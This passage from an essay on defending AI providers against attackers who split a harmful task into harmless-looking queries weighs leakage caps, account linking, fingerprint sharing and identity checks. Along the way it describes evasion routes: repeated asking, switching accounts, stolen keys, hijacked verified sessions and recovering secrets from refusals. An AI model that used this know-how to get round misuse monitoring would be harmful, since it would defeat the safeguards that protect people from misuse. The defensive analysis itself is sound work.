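A rise from 10% to 90% leaks 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but leaks only 0.02, because the attacker still has little idea whether the answer is right.

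The provider caps the expected leakage of each reply at ε, even for the most revealing question and the best-placed attacker. Then *k* replies leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for dependence between the replies. One way to meet the cap is to give the real answer with probability *t* and a blank reply otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer.

Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 1.98, and the provider allows a total of 0.2 over ten questions. If we ignore the dependence term, each reply may leak 0.02, so *t* is about 1% and honest users get a blank about 99 times out of 100. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness falls in exactly this proportion. They also prove that, under any mechanism that meets the cap, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know has little to do with the forbidden answer, or if the replies make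 attackers more confident of something harmless.

Even with that tradeoff, the cap limits only an average, so an attacker who asks for the most revealing answer ten times has almost a 10% chance of getting it in full.

The provider could spare honest users by setting *t* separately for each question, but the system would then answer both payroll headcount questions, since neither answer reveals much about Anna by itself. The dependence term is meant for such cases, but to estimate it the provider must know which answers reveal more when combined. The provider must also count *k* across all of a person's accounts, so even with the bound it still needs to know who is asking.

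*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's ordinary outputs contain traces of a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. A specially trained adversary recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Linking accounts and sharing warnings

Isak and Dressman suggest that a provider could link accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses. Brown and colleagues add that opening new accounts takes money and effort, and that an attacker's switching between accounts may itself look unusual.

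Wrong links are a serious problem because they combine strangers' records. Suppose an attack has five components, and an honest user in some field has an independent 10% chance of needing each one during a year. One such user in 100,000 would need all five. If 20 of these users share a university's network address and the provider treats them as one person, their joint record has a 52% chance of containing all five.

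Stolen access causes the opposite error by making one person's requests appear under someone else's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a month-long political hacking campaign run entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. A link between accounts should therefore lead to an investigation rather than directly to a ban. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes such a system for fraud at an online platform. It gives human analysts a list of linked users, and they decide whether to block anyone. Users can appeal.

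No provider can link the requests it receives to those sent to a competitor. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but only after it has found an operation. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a faster exchange, in which services convert suspicious prompts into short fingerprints and compare those instead of the text. This protects privacy, but services share fingerprints only of prompts they already suspect, and a well-chosen piece of a harmful task arouses no suspicion. Sharing records of every user would catch more, but it would put everyone's conversations under a common surveillance system. It would still miss requests to models that people run on their own computers.

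### Verifying identity or accepting some leakage

A provider could require proof of identity, as banks do, but only in sensitive fields. New accounts would then be harder to get, and the provider could answer a verified researcher more freely than an anonymous user, so refusals would block less legitimate work. But the requirement would shut out people who lack accepted documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A verified person can also be malicious. Anthropic describes criminals who tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions.

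It usually makes sense to answer the harmless requests, even though some answers will help attackers, and to put the control at the point where an attacker has to act on the combined answers. A company can't stop an impostor from getting help with a cover letter, but it can check the applicant's identity before giving them access to its systems. If the answers are the last thing a defender can control and the possible harm is catastrophic, the AI provider may have to refuse useful requests and verify the people it makes exceptions for.
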